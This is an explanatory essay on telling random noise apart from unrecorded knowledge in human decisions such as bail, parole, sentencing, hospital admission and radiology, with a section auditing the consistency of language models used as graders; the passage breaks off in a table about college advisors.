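A changed answer isn't always occasion noise. A surgeon may have read new research or had a bad experience with an operation between the two surveys. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. Fingerprints leave less room for a change in professional opinion, yet examiners sometimes change their conclusions when they see the same prints weeks later, according to strategy+business.

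The counts of different types of noise in the review by Dlugos and colleagues are less reliable. In one of the studies, some doctors ordered many treatments and others few, regardless of the case. Dlugos and colleagues classify this as stable pattern noise, but it is level noise by the definitions in their own table.

In their book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively suggest that occasion noise is usually the smallest component and stable pattern noise the largest. If so, most of the chance variation comes from who gets the case, and less from when that person decides.

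### Hungry judges or a different queue?

Researchers have also looked for occasion noise in records of real decisions, where nobody sees the same case twice. In 2011, Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges made more favourable decisions just after meal breaks. Writers on courts often cite this as evidence of occasion noise, taking it to mean that parole depended partly on how long ago the judges had eaten, as in *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making*.

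Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the cases had not come up in random order. According to a footnote in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), they attributed much of the meal-break pattern to this ordering.

A made-up example shows how that could work. Suppose a board grants parole to 60% of prisoners who have a lawyer and 20% of those who don't, regardless of the time of day. Nine of the first ten prisoners after lunch have lawyers, but only two of the last ten before the next break do.

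| | With a lawyer | Without a lawyer | Expected grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten hearings | 9 | 1 | 9 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 5.6 |
| Last ten hearings | 2 | 8 | 2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.8 |

The success rate falls by half even though nobody on the board gets tired. If the file records the time of each hearing but not who had a lawyer, the decline looks like an effect of hunger. Adding a column for who had a lawyer would reveal the mistake.

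The reply weakens the evidence for occasion noise, but it accounts for "much" of the pattern and not necessarily all of it, so breaks may still have an effect. A board could test this by hearing its cases in random order. If tiredness makes judges stricter, they would still become stricter before lunch, while differences caused by the original order of cases would average out.

### When a model of the judge beats the judge

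If occasion noise makes people less accurate, a formula fitted to a judge's past decisions can improve on the judge. The formula weighs the facts as the judge usually does, but always gives the same answer to the same facts. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg made this argument about clinical judgment in 1970, and Wahid and colleagues quote the book's slogan for it, "the model of you beats you".

Arbuzov suggests that the improvement could occur because the formula removes occasion noise and keeps everything else. He doesn't fit this explanation to measurements, so we can't use it to estimate how large the improvement usually is.

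The explanation also depends on an assumption about hidden context. Suppose the right sentence depends on the recorded facts and on one fact that the record lacks. The judge knows that fact and allows for it correctly. Let *t* be the typical error that comes from the judge's steady tastes, *e* the occasion noise, and *h* the amount by which the hidden fact typically changes the right answer. If the three are unrelated and the formula copies the judge's tastes perfectly, then:

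judge's mean squared error = *t*² + *e*²

formula's mean squared error = *t*² + *h*²

The formula is more accurate than the judge only if *e* is greater than *h*. With *t* = 2 years, *e* = 1.5 years and no hidden fact, the judge's error is 6.25 and the formula's is 4. If a hidden fact typically changes the right sentence by two years, the formula's error rises to 8 and the judge is more accurate. In both cases the formula keeps the judge's steady tastes, including any prejudice that follows from the recorded facts.

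An audit with written cases is the most favourable setting for the formula, because everyone has the same information and *h* is therefore zero. At the refund desk, a formula that granted every late request would remove the random variation if the clerks had been deciding by chance. But if they had been responding to illness, they would have made better decisions without the formula.

### Steady disagreement can have a reason

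Stable pattern noise is the hardest kind to interpret, because a person who always treats a certain type of case differently may have a reason. Clancy and colleagues asked the judges what they hoped to achieve with some of their sentences. In one fraud case, 38% wanted to rehabilitate the offender, 30% to deter other people, and 26% to deter the offender from reoffending. A majority chose the same goal in only three of the 16 cases.

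In about half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender from committing more crimes gave longer prison terms, and those who aimed at rehabilitation gave shorter ones. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentence, so some may have named a goal to justify it. But if a judge is consistently harsh across eight robbery cards, that harshness probably reflects more than a passing mood.

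Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three qualified examiners grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Each examiner had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer. The examiners' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

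Nearly all of the disagreement came from one question. Alpha was −0.34, worse than chance, on the five answers to that question and 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two. In three of the five, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The grading rules allow up to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 points if the reasoning is good, but they don't specify how to score an answer with this omission.

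| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Third disputed answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average of the other 12 answers | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

Examiner A was only slightly stricter than the others elsewhere, so level noise explains little of this gap. Examiner A also treated all three answers similarly, which suggests the examiner was applying a rule rather than being swayed by mood. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that both readings are legitimate because the regulation leaves the point open.

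That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The minority is one person, nobody asked the examiners to grade the answers again, and with only 15 answers the human alpha could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.71. The study does show that an average over many cases can hide where people disagree. An exam board that saw only the 0.36 might send all three examiners for retraining instead of adding one sentence to its rules. Whether it should also accept both grades in the meantime depends on what the rules permit.

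### Auditing language models

Many organisations now use language models to grade or decide, and researchers have begun to audit the models in the same way. Occasion noise is much easier to measure in a model than in a person, because running the model again costs little and its previous answer doesn't affect the new one unless someone includes it in the prompt.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between repeated scores for the same question made up 44.7% of the variance. The newer model was more consistent. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that three models differed from each other two to four times as much as a single model's ten runs differed from each other.

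When AI models do the rating, the choice of model matters, just as the choice of judge does. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyses ratings of whether AI responses are safe. Consistent differences between the rating models (level noise) accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their different reactions to particular responses (pattern noise) accounted for another 16.7%. Most of the responses were clearly safe, and the models disagreed mainly about the 6% that were borderline.

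*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) also found agreement on clear cases. It compared four models using kappa, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Pairs of models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on material with clear answers, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text.

Irrelevant details, such as writing style, can change a decision. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) gave models the same complaint written in different styles and recorded whether they would award money. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% with GPT-5-mini. A refund agent with the same flaw would treat some customers differently because of how they write, and the fields on the form would not show this.

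On some tasks, models' judgments vary less than people's. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians and models rated the same patient scenarios. When the scenario allowed a long visit, the median standard deviation for one patient was 0.77 among physicians and 0.40 among models. With a short visit, it rose to 1.39 among physicians and 0.55 among models.

More consistent grading isn't necessarily better grading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 language models grade the Thai exam. Three leading models reached an alpha of 0.77, about twice that of the human examiners. But on the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave grades close to those of examiners B and C, and none consistently graded as A did. If A's reading of the rules is legitimate, the models' agreement hides an open question about how to apply the rules, which was visible when the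 human examiners disagreed.

Adding more models to a panel may not help, because averaging removes only the errors that they don't share. According to Arbuzov, if the biases of *k* judges have a correlation of *ρ*, the panel reduces bias only as well as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges would. For 12 judges with a correlation of 0.9, that is 12 / 10.9, or about 1.1 judges.

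## Do later outcomes show that people knew something the record lacks?

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well, but Meehl described a case in which anyone should overrule one. An equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to have played a part in the equation's data, so it has no term for them, even though this one matters more than everything the equation includes.

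A judge who detains a defendant with a good record, or a doctor who admits a patient with a low risk score, may have noticed a decisive fact that the record lacks. But people can also wrongly think a case is special. Meehl's answer was to count how often clinicians are right when they say a case is special.

We can do something similar with records of past decisions, by taking cases that look identical in the file and checking what happened after people decided them differently. If patients whom doctors admitted got worse more often than identical-looking patients whom they sent home, the doctors probably knew something that the file lacks. If both groups fared alike, the choices look like noise, at least as far as that outcome is concerned. In the notation, noise implies that

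P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X)

so once we know the recorded features, the choice tells us nothing more about the outcome. This reasoning requires that the choice does not itself change the outcome. Without that condition, it runs into the proof about college advisors, in which a timetable that simply helped most students produced the same data as expert knowledge.

### What two formulas leave unexplained

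Psychologists have looked for knowledge that the record lacks since the 1960s using the lens model, which Egon Brunswik proposed and Tucker turned into an equation in 1964. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their ratings and how long the patients lived was almost exactly zero.

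To find out why judges do well or badly, a researcher fits two formulas to the same recorded features, such as nine properties of each slide. One formula predicts the outcome and the other predicts the judge's rating. The lens model equation then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

| Symbol | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | correlation between the judgments and the outcomes | 0.55 |
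| G | correlation between the predictions of the two formulas | 0.81 |
| R_e | how well the recorded features predict the outcome | 0.79 |
| R_s | how well the recorded features predict the judgments | 0.80 |
| C | correlation between the errors of the two formulas | 0.05 |

The averages come from Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, who combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks.

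C is the part that could reveal a broken leg. Suppose a pathologist rates some patients as sicker than the pathologist's own formula predicts. C is positive if those patients also tend to die sooner than the nine recorded properties suggest. This would happen if the pathologist had spotted something important that is not among those properties.

With the average values, the first part of the equation is 0.51 and the part with C is only 0.02. They don't add up to exactly 0.55 because averages from many tasks need not fit the equation. Replacing the judges with their own formulas would raise R_s to 1, and accuracy would then be G × R_e, which averages 0.64. So on these tasks, inconsistency reduced people's accuracy by more than anything their formulas missed increased it.

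But C varied widely with the task and the person's expertise. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean C of 0.03 when the researcher gave people the relevant facts and 0.13 when people had to find the facts themselves. The mean was 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. Formulas also had a smaller advantage over people who were experienced or gathered their own information.

The overall figure of 0.05 probably understates what professionals know at work. About four fifths of the tasks took place in laboratories, where an experimenter often invented the data and supplied every fact, so participants had nothing else to know. Many of the papers on experiments reported no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted the missing values as zero. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a slightly higher average of 0.08 from earlier research.

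A positive C is also ambiguous. The formulas only add up weighted features, but a doctor may know that low blood pressure is most dangerous when combined with a fast pulse. If the doctor is right, both formulas will make errors on the same patients, and C will be positive even though the file contains both measurements. The doctor's advantage then comes from using X better, not from knowing U.

### Swapping decisions between matched patients

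Comparing only cases with the same recorded features avoids this ambiguity, because any formula based on those features, however complicated, gives such cases the same result. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a statistical test called ExpertTest.

The test pairs patients with identical features and tosses a coin for each pair. If the coin lands heads, the two patients swap decisions but keep their own outcomes. The test then counts the errors in the altered file, where an error is admitting a patient who turns out not to need admission or sending home one who does. After repeating the tosses and the count many times, it measures how often the altered files contain no more errors than the real one.

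If the doctors knew nothing beyond the recorded features, which of two matched patients they admitted was a matter of chance, so the altered files were as likely to occur as the real one. The real file should have about as many errors as the altered files have on average. If it has far fewer errors than nearly all of them, the doctors' choices contained information about the outcomes that the recorded features do not.

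Most pairs contribute nothing to the result. If a doctor admitted both patients, or if both had the same outcome, swapping the decisions leaves the number of errors unchanged.

| Decisions in the pair | Outcomes in the pair | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| the same | any | none |
| one admitted, one sent home | the same | none |
| one admitted, one sent home | only the admitted patient needed care | errors rise from 0 to 2 |
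| one admitted, one sent home | only the patient sent home needed care | errors fall from 2 to 0 |

Any swap that changes the number of errors either adds both a needless admission and a missed patient or removes both. So the result is the same whether the hospital considers a missed patient slightly worse than a needless admission or a hundred times worse.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit them. A patient counted as needing admission if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days.

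For comparison, the study used the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. The score has nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse, whether the patient fainted, and the patient's sex, which affects how the score counts one of the blood tests. Patients matched if they had the same values for all nine.

| Matched pairs | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
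| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

The doctors' decisions and the outcomes both differed in only 44 of 1,000 pairs. In 42 of those, the doctor had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other home. If the doctors had chosen at random, they would have been equally likely to admit either patient in each of these pairs, and they would have chosen correctly in at least 42 of the 44 less than once in ten billion tries.

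The table also shows how easily a small sample can hide expertise. The result for the first 100 pairs alone would have narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 level, although the doctors were the same. So finding no clear link between choices and outcomes is weak evidence of noise unless the file contains many matched cases that people decided differently.

Large files with many features have few exact matches, so the test has to pair patients who are merely similar. This quickly weakens its guarantee against false alarms. If slight differences between paired patients make the true chance of a swap 50.1% instead of 50% in each of 1,000 pairs, the upper limit on the false alarm rate could rise by 63 percentage points. The 1,000 pairs in the table match exactly, so they avoid this problem.

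### Knowing more but deciding worse

The same doctors did no better than the score, and arguably worse:

| Rule | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted among those who needed it | Sent home among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
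| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is correct most often, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care, which no hospital is likely to accept. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 is more realistic. That rule would have admitted nearly as many of the patients who needed care as the doctors did, and fewer people overall.

People can know something an algorithm doesn't and still make worse predictions. Alur and colleagues imagine an expert who sees both a recorded feature X and a hidden fact U but judges each only as good or bad. An algorithm that measures X precisely can be more accurate than this expert, even though it can't learn anything from U. A hospital that replaced its doctors with the algorithm might therefore make better decisions on average and still lose useful information. Ideally, it would combine the algorithm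 with the doctors' judgment.

The result shows that the doctors' choices contained some extra information, but not how much. Doctors admitted 86% of all patients, so in most matched pairs they admitted both, and those pairs don't show whether the doctors could tell the two patients apart. A very small p-value means only that chance is a poor explanation for the result in the 42 pairs.

In this study, "hidden" also means only that something is missing from the score's nine inputs, and the hospital knew much more than those inputs. Blood thinners can make bleeding worse, for example, but the score doesn't include them. Some patients' electronic records list such medicines, and a doctor can ask the other patients. If the doctors were reacting to blood thinners listed in the records, an algorithm with that one extra input could have done the same.

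Even the nine inputs are coarser than what the doctors saw. The score sorts blood tests and blood pressure into bands, so two patients with identical inputs may have had different readings. Doctors who used the exact readings would have seemed to have hidden knowledge.

The pairs could also mix patients from different hospitals. If one hospital received sicker patients and also admitted a larger share of them, admissions would track outcomes even if no doctor could tell two similar patients apart. Matching patients within each hospital would rule this out. All of these explanations involve something the nine inputs omit, but only some are a reason to keep a doctor in the decision.

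### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

A court never finds out whether a defendant it kept in jail would have come to trial if released. Likewise, a bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. This is called the selective labels problem, because the record contains outcomes only for people who received a certain decision.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, points out that if judges also respond to facts outside the file, we can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same file. Making that assumption rules out hidden context, which the analysis was meant to look for.

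Suppose a hundred defendants have identical files. Half of them have a stable home, which the judge learns in court, and 10% of this group would miss their trial if released. The other half have nowhere to live, and 50% would miss it. The judge releases everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. An analyst who sees only the released defendants will estimate the risk at 10% for all hundred. If a court followed that estimate and released everyone, 30% would miss their trial.

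Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, offer a partial remedy called sensitivity analysis. They add a hidden fact to their model, such as how responsible a defendant seems in court, and let it influence both the judge's decision and the chance that the defendant returns for later court dates. They then calculate how much the predicted effects of a new policy would change if this influence were weak or strong. The method can show that a conclusion holds under any plausible amount of hidden context, but it can't measure how much there was. They also find that a model can often rank defendants correctly by risk even when its estimates of the level of risk are wrong.

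The emergency-room study had a milder version of the problem. The hospitals could see whether patients returned after going home, and a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure. Alur and colleagues argue that this greatly reduces the problem. Some of it may remain, because a specialist might treat an admitted patient for bleeding that would have stopped without treatment at home. The admission would then count as correct, and the emergency doctors would look better informed than they were.

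Random assignment provides a stronger solution for courts, because judges differ in how many people they release. If each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, the lenient judges' cases show what happens to people whom stricter colleagues would have jailed. Suppose that three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of their defendants, and that 10%, 12% and 14% of those released then miss their trial or commit a crime. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 16% for all defendants. The estimate assumes that the trend continues at the same rate, so it is most reliable when some judges already release almost everybody.

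### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues used this approach to study 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, but the judge makes the final decision. Judges there are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime, so their decisions have an unusually clear standard of success.

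The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she prefers to release more people. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. If she ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does and is only more lenient, her misconduct rate will equal that estimate.

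On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The random comparison is less surprising given that the defendants in jail appear to have been much less risky, on average, than those the judges released. Among the released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those in jail would have committed misconduct if released. That number is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% would change it a lot.

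These figures depend heavily on the random assignment of cases. When Angelova and colleagues did without it and made the best and worst possible assumptions about the jailed defendants, they could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%. Even with random assignment, the estimate of nearly 70% has a standard error of 14 points, and most estimates for individual judges are too uncertain to tell the good judges from the bad. But the differences between judges were not just luck, since those who did relatively well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correction for statistical noise.

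To see where the differences came from, the researchers divided the judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts available to it in nearly the same way. The researchers then trained a model on each group's decisions, using only those facts. Each model was a modern version of the formula in the lens model, and the two performed almost identically.

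The skilled judges did better than the models of their own decisions, while the less skilled judges did worse than theirs. So when the skilled judges departed from their usual pattern, they were often responding to something that mattered, whereas the less skilled judges mostly added errors. In the lens model, these departures are the part of a decision that the recorded facts can't explain.

This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had sorted the judges by their results. The cutoff was also generous, since the skilled group included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence suggestive and note that 62 judges is a small sample.

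Much of the extra information was written down. The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that included details the algorithm did not use. Less skilled judges were more likely than skilled ones to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict risk, and to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. In a survey, the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race, while the skilled judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

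The records also show something close to occasion noise. Sometimes a judge saw a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial. That arrest has almost no bearing on the next defendant's case, but over the following four shifts the less skilled judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no clear drop in misconduct. The skilled judges' release rate hardly changed.

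Other studies of bail have mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Rambachan used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. But in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with a widely used risk score and found that the score made more errors, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it.

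Whether unrecorded knowledge improves decisions therefore depends on who is deciding and which algorithm their decisions are compared with. A developer who relied on the average over all 62 judges would have concluded that overrides are worthless and discarded the knowledge of the few judges who used it well.

### Different thresholds and different skill

Two radiologists may disagree about a chest X-ray because they have different thresholds. Both see the same faint shadow and assign it the same probability of pneumonia, but one makes the diagnosis at 20% and the other only at 40%. They may also disagree because one is more skilled at telling pneumonia from other causes of shadows. The record shows only that one diagnoses pneumonia more often.

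Outcomes help to distinguish the two. In this invented example, each radiologist sees 1,000 similar patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia:

| | Diagnoses | Cases found | Cases missed | Share of undiagnosed patients who have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 100 | 70 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Radiologist B: as skilled as A, lower threshold | 200 | 85 | 15 | 1.9% |
| Radiologist C: less skilled than A, lower threshold | 200 | 60 | 40 | 5.0% |

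In *Selection with Skills*, a talk on real diagnoses, Chan reports that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had a higher share of missed cases among the patients they cleared, as C does. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, the ones who diagnosed it more often would miss fewer cases, as B does.

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) uses a model of these decisions to estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. The research covers more than 4 million possible cases of pneumonia, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

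Thresholds and skill are connected. In the model, radiologists consider missing pneumonia worse than diagnosing it in a healthy patient, so a less skilled radiologist, who is less sure which patients are healthy, has good reason to diagnose more patients with it. Ordering C to use A's threshold would reduce false alarms, but C would miss even more cases. Chan and colleagues conclude that training radiologists would work better than imposing a uniform guideline.

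The bail data show a similar pattern. Angelova and colleagues found almost no relation between a judge's release rate and the misconduct rate among the people released, and judges with the same release rate had very different misconduct rates. If judges differed only in leniency, the more lenient ones would release riskier people and have higher misconduct rates.

Differences in skill complicate the choice between discretion, noise and hidden context. A hospital may let its radiologists use different thresholds if each can defend how they weigh missed diagnoses against false alarms, but it probably won't regard a weaker ability to read X-rays as discretion. A noise audit without outcomes can't distinguish the two, because either can produce the same steady gap between two radiologists.

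### When the decision changes the outcome

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect the outcome. For example, if a refund makes customers loyal, the clerks will seem to have recognised customers who were already loyal.

Such effects can also hide real knowledge. Suppose twenty patients have identical files. A doctor notices signs of serious bleeding in ten of them and admits those ten. All ten would have got worse at home, but treatment prevents this in nine. Of the ten patients she sends home, one gets worse. The same share of each group gets worse, so her choices look random from the outcomes, even though she correctly identified ten patients who were in danger.

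The emergency-room study partly avoided this problem by counting an urgent procedure as a bad outcome, so a patient whom specialists treated successfully still counted as having needed admission. This works only where the file records the treatment as a separate event. If rest and observation on the ward had prevented the bleeding from getting worse, the admission would have looked needless in the file.

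The bail researchers dealt with the effect of jail more directly, by estimating what each group of defendants would have done if released. They could do this because the decision had two main options, many judges were lenient, and chance largely determined which judge heard each case. Few organisations assign work largely by chance. A refund desk could start assigning future requests at random, but it can't change how last year's were assigned.

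### Aims that the outcome does not measure

Comparing choices with outcomes also requires knowing what people were trying to achieve. A judge may impose a long sentence to punish a serious crime or to deter others, even if the offender is unlikely to reoffend. Someone who checks only for new offences will conclude that the sentence was unnecessary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

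Bail is a good setting for such studies because the law limits judges to one aim, but judges may still have others. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis in different ways. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they analyzed cases separately by the defendant's race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge, the share was never below 74%. Judges who were more accurate also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the other judges' lower accuracy.

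These checks make it less likely that the judges were successfully pursuing some other goal, but they cover only goals that the researchers thought of and could measure. The law forbids other aims in these decisions, so a judge who releases a man so that he can look after his children has made an error by the legal standard, even if her choice was deliberate. Where the rules permit that aim, the same choice could be a proper use of discretion.

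The measured outcome may also not accurately reflect the one that matters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that many crimes go unreported and that the number of recorded offences depends partly on police resources. If officers patrol one district more heavily, its residents will look riskier than people elsewhere who behave the same way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in measures such as missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

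For some decisions, no later event would show whether the decider was right. A clerk may make refund exceptions for bereaved customers without affecting sales, complaints or anything else the firm records. If an analyst compared her refunds and refusals with later outcomes, her choices would look like noise, even though each depended on a fact about the customer.

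## What do case files and people's own reasons reveal?

The clerk who makes exceptions for bereaved customers may have written down why, or could explain if asked. Many organisations keep notes, forms and recordings whose contents are never entered into a table. Researchers have begun to study these records, and have also asked people for their reasons. This work can uncover facts that no statistical test would find, but people are sometimes wrong about why they chose something.

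### The decisions that no simple rule explains

Manchanda and colleagues studied bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Most people arrested there for a misdemeanor go home without a hearing, but some first see a magistrate, such as those accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while awaiting trial. After hearing from a prosecutor and a public defender, the magistrate chooses between a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, and a secured bond, which requires money before release. In 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, 21 magistrates granted a personal bond 17.5% of the time.

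For each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees that predict the choice from recorded features such as age, charge and past warrants. Different trees can do about equally well, and one may get a case right that another gets wrong. The researchers therefore used an algorithm that lists every tree with at most five levels of questions and a score within 1% of the best, whereas analysts usually keep only the best tree. One magistrate had 1,188 such trees and another had seven.

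A decision counts as unexplained if every one of the magistrate's trees gets it wrong. This was true of 2% to 33% of each magistrate's decisions, and about 18% overall. The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 unexplained cases, including the magistrates' written reasons, and traced all 100 to one of three causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Error in the data | The dataset showed a personal bond, but the magistrate's comments argued against one, and the form had boxes ticked for more than one type of bond. |
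| Events outside the county | A defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, so the magistrate gave him a personal bond. |
| Details with no field | Two men faced the same class of family assault charge, but one had been much more violent. |

In the last example, a man who had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle got a personal bond, while a man who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child got a secured bond. The data record the charge but not how violent the assault was. Manchanda and colleagues call all three causes "noise" because they make the magistrates harder to model, but under the definitions used here they are hidden context.

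The researchers don't report reading a similar sample of decisions that the trees did explain, so the result of 100 out of 100 is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly every hearing brings up details that no database holds, so a reader looking for the reason behind a surprising decision will usually find something. Suppose an injured victim comes up in 90 of 100 cases with surprising secured bonds. If one comes up in only 10 of 100 similar cases that ended in a personal bond, the injury probably mattered. If one comes up in 90 of those too, the injury doesn't explain the difference. Finding a fact in the record also doesn't show that it led to the decision, because a magistrate swayed by a bad mood would still have written down the facts of the case.

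The two assaults are closer to a fair comparison because the charges match and the violence differs, but they are a single pair the researchers picked as an illustration. The paperwork is also uneven, since magistrates have to give reasons for a secured bond but not for a personal one.

### Twenty-one sets of habits

The researchers then set the unexplained cases aside and fitted one tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of these decisions. The match rates are high partly because the researchers had already removed the decisions that trees get wrong. If they removed 18% of a magistrate's cases and the tree matched 85% of the rest, it would account for only about 70% of all that magistrate's decisions.

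A rule that never grants a personal bond would also match 82.5% of the decisions in the full file. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy separately for each type of bond and averaged the two results. That rule would score 50% on this measure, while the tree for Magistrate 4 scored 93%, so the trees describe real habits.

These habits vary a great deal. Age was important for all 21 magistrates and the number of past warrants for 19. For 12 of them, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important features. This doesn't prove that those magistrates considered race, since race may be correlated with something missing from the data. Some habits make sense only after reading the files. A few magistrates seemed to favour defendants whom the immigration authorities wanted to detain, but the paperwork suggested that they granted these defendants a personal bond because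 they expected those authorities to take custody of them.

The trees for Magistrate 16 mispredicted about 6% of that magistrate's own decisions but a much larger share of those made by Magistrates 1 and 8. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for Magistrates 4 and 9 predicted different decisions 94% of the time.

Because no two magistrates decided the same case, Manchanda and colleagues also compared similar ones. They paired a case from one magistrate with a similar case from the same magistrate and with a similar case from a colleague, about a thousand times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases got the same result 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

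The 55% is close to random guessing, as the paper describes it, only if both results were equally common. In this file 82.5% of cases ended in the same result, so two cases drawn at random would match 0.825² + 0.175² = 71% of the time. The paper doesn't mention balancing the two results in this experiment, so the 55% is hard to interpret alone. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative, but it may be too large because the researchers had already removed many of the decisions in which magistrates departed from their own habits. The magistrates' caseloads also differed somewhat, so one magistrate's cases may have resembled each other more than they resembled a colleague's.

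Even so, the tree comparisons and the matching experiment both point to steady differences between magistrates. The same file can therefore contain two kinds of inconsistency. If Magistrate 4 releases a young defendant and Magistrate 9 requires bail money in a case that looks the same, they most likely have different habits. If one magistrate, whose decisions are usually consistent, treats two such defendants differently, it makes more sense to look for a missing fact.

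### What college advisors wrote down

The college advisors whose decisions Schechtman and colleagues studied worked at Georgia State University. In a trial with students who entered in 2016, five of them held 5,269 meetings. They ticked what they had done on a list of 20 actions and wrote 1,888 optional comments. The researchers adapted the swapping test from the emergency-room study to check whether each action was linked to later results among students who had looked alike when they enrolled. Five actions passed:

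| Action | Students who received it were | Meetings | Comments that give a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a schedule | more likely to return the next term | 1,915 | 243 |
| Develop a degree plan | more likely to get high grades | 2,384 | 6 |
| Ask the student to book an appointment | less likely to get high grades | 1,343 | 157 |
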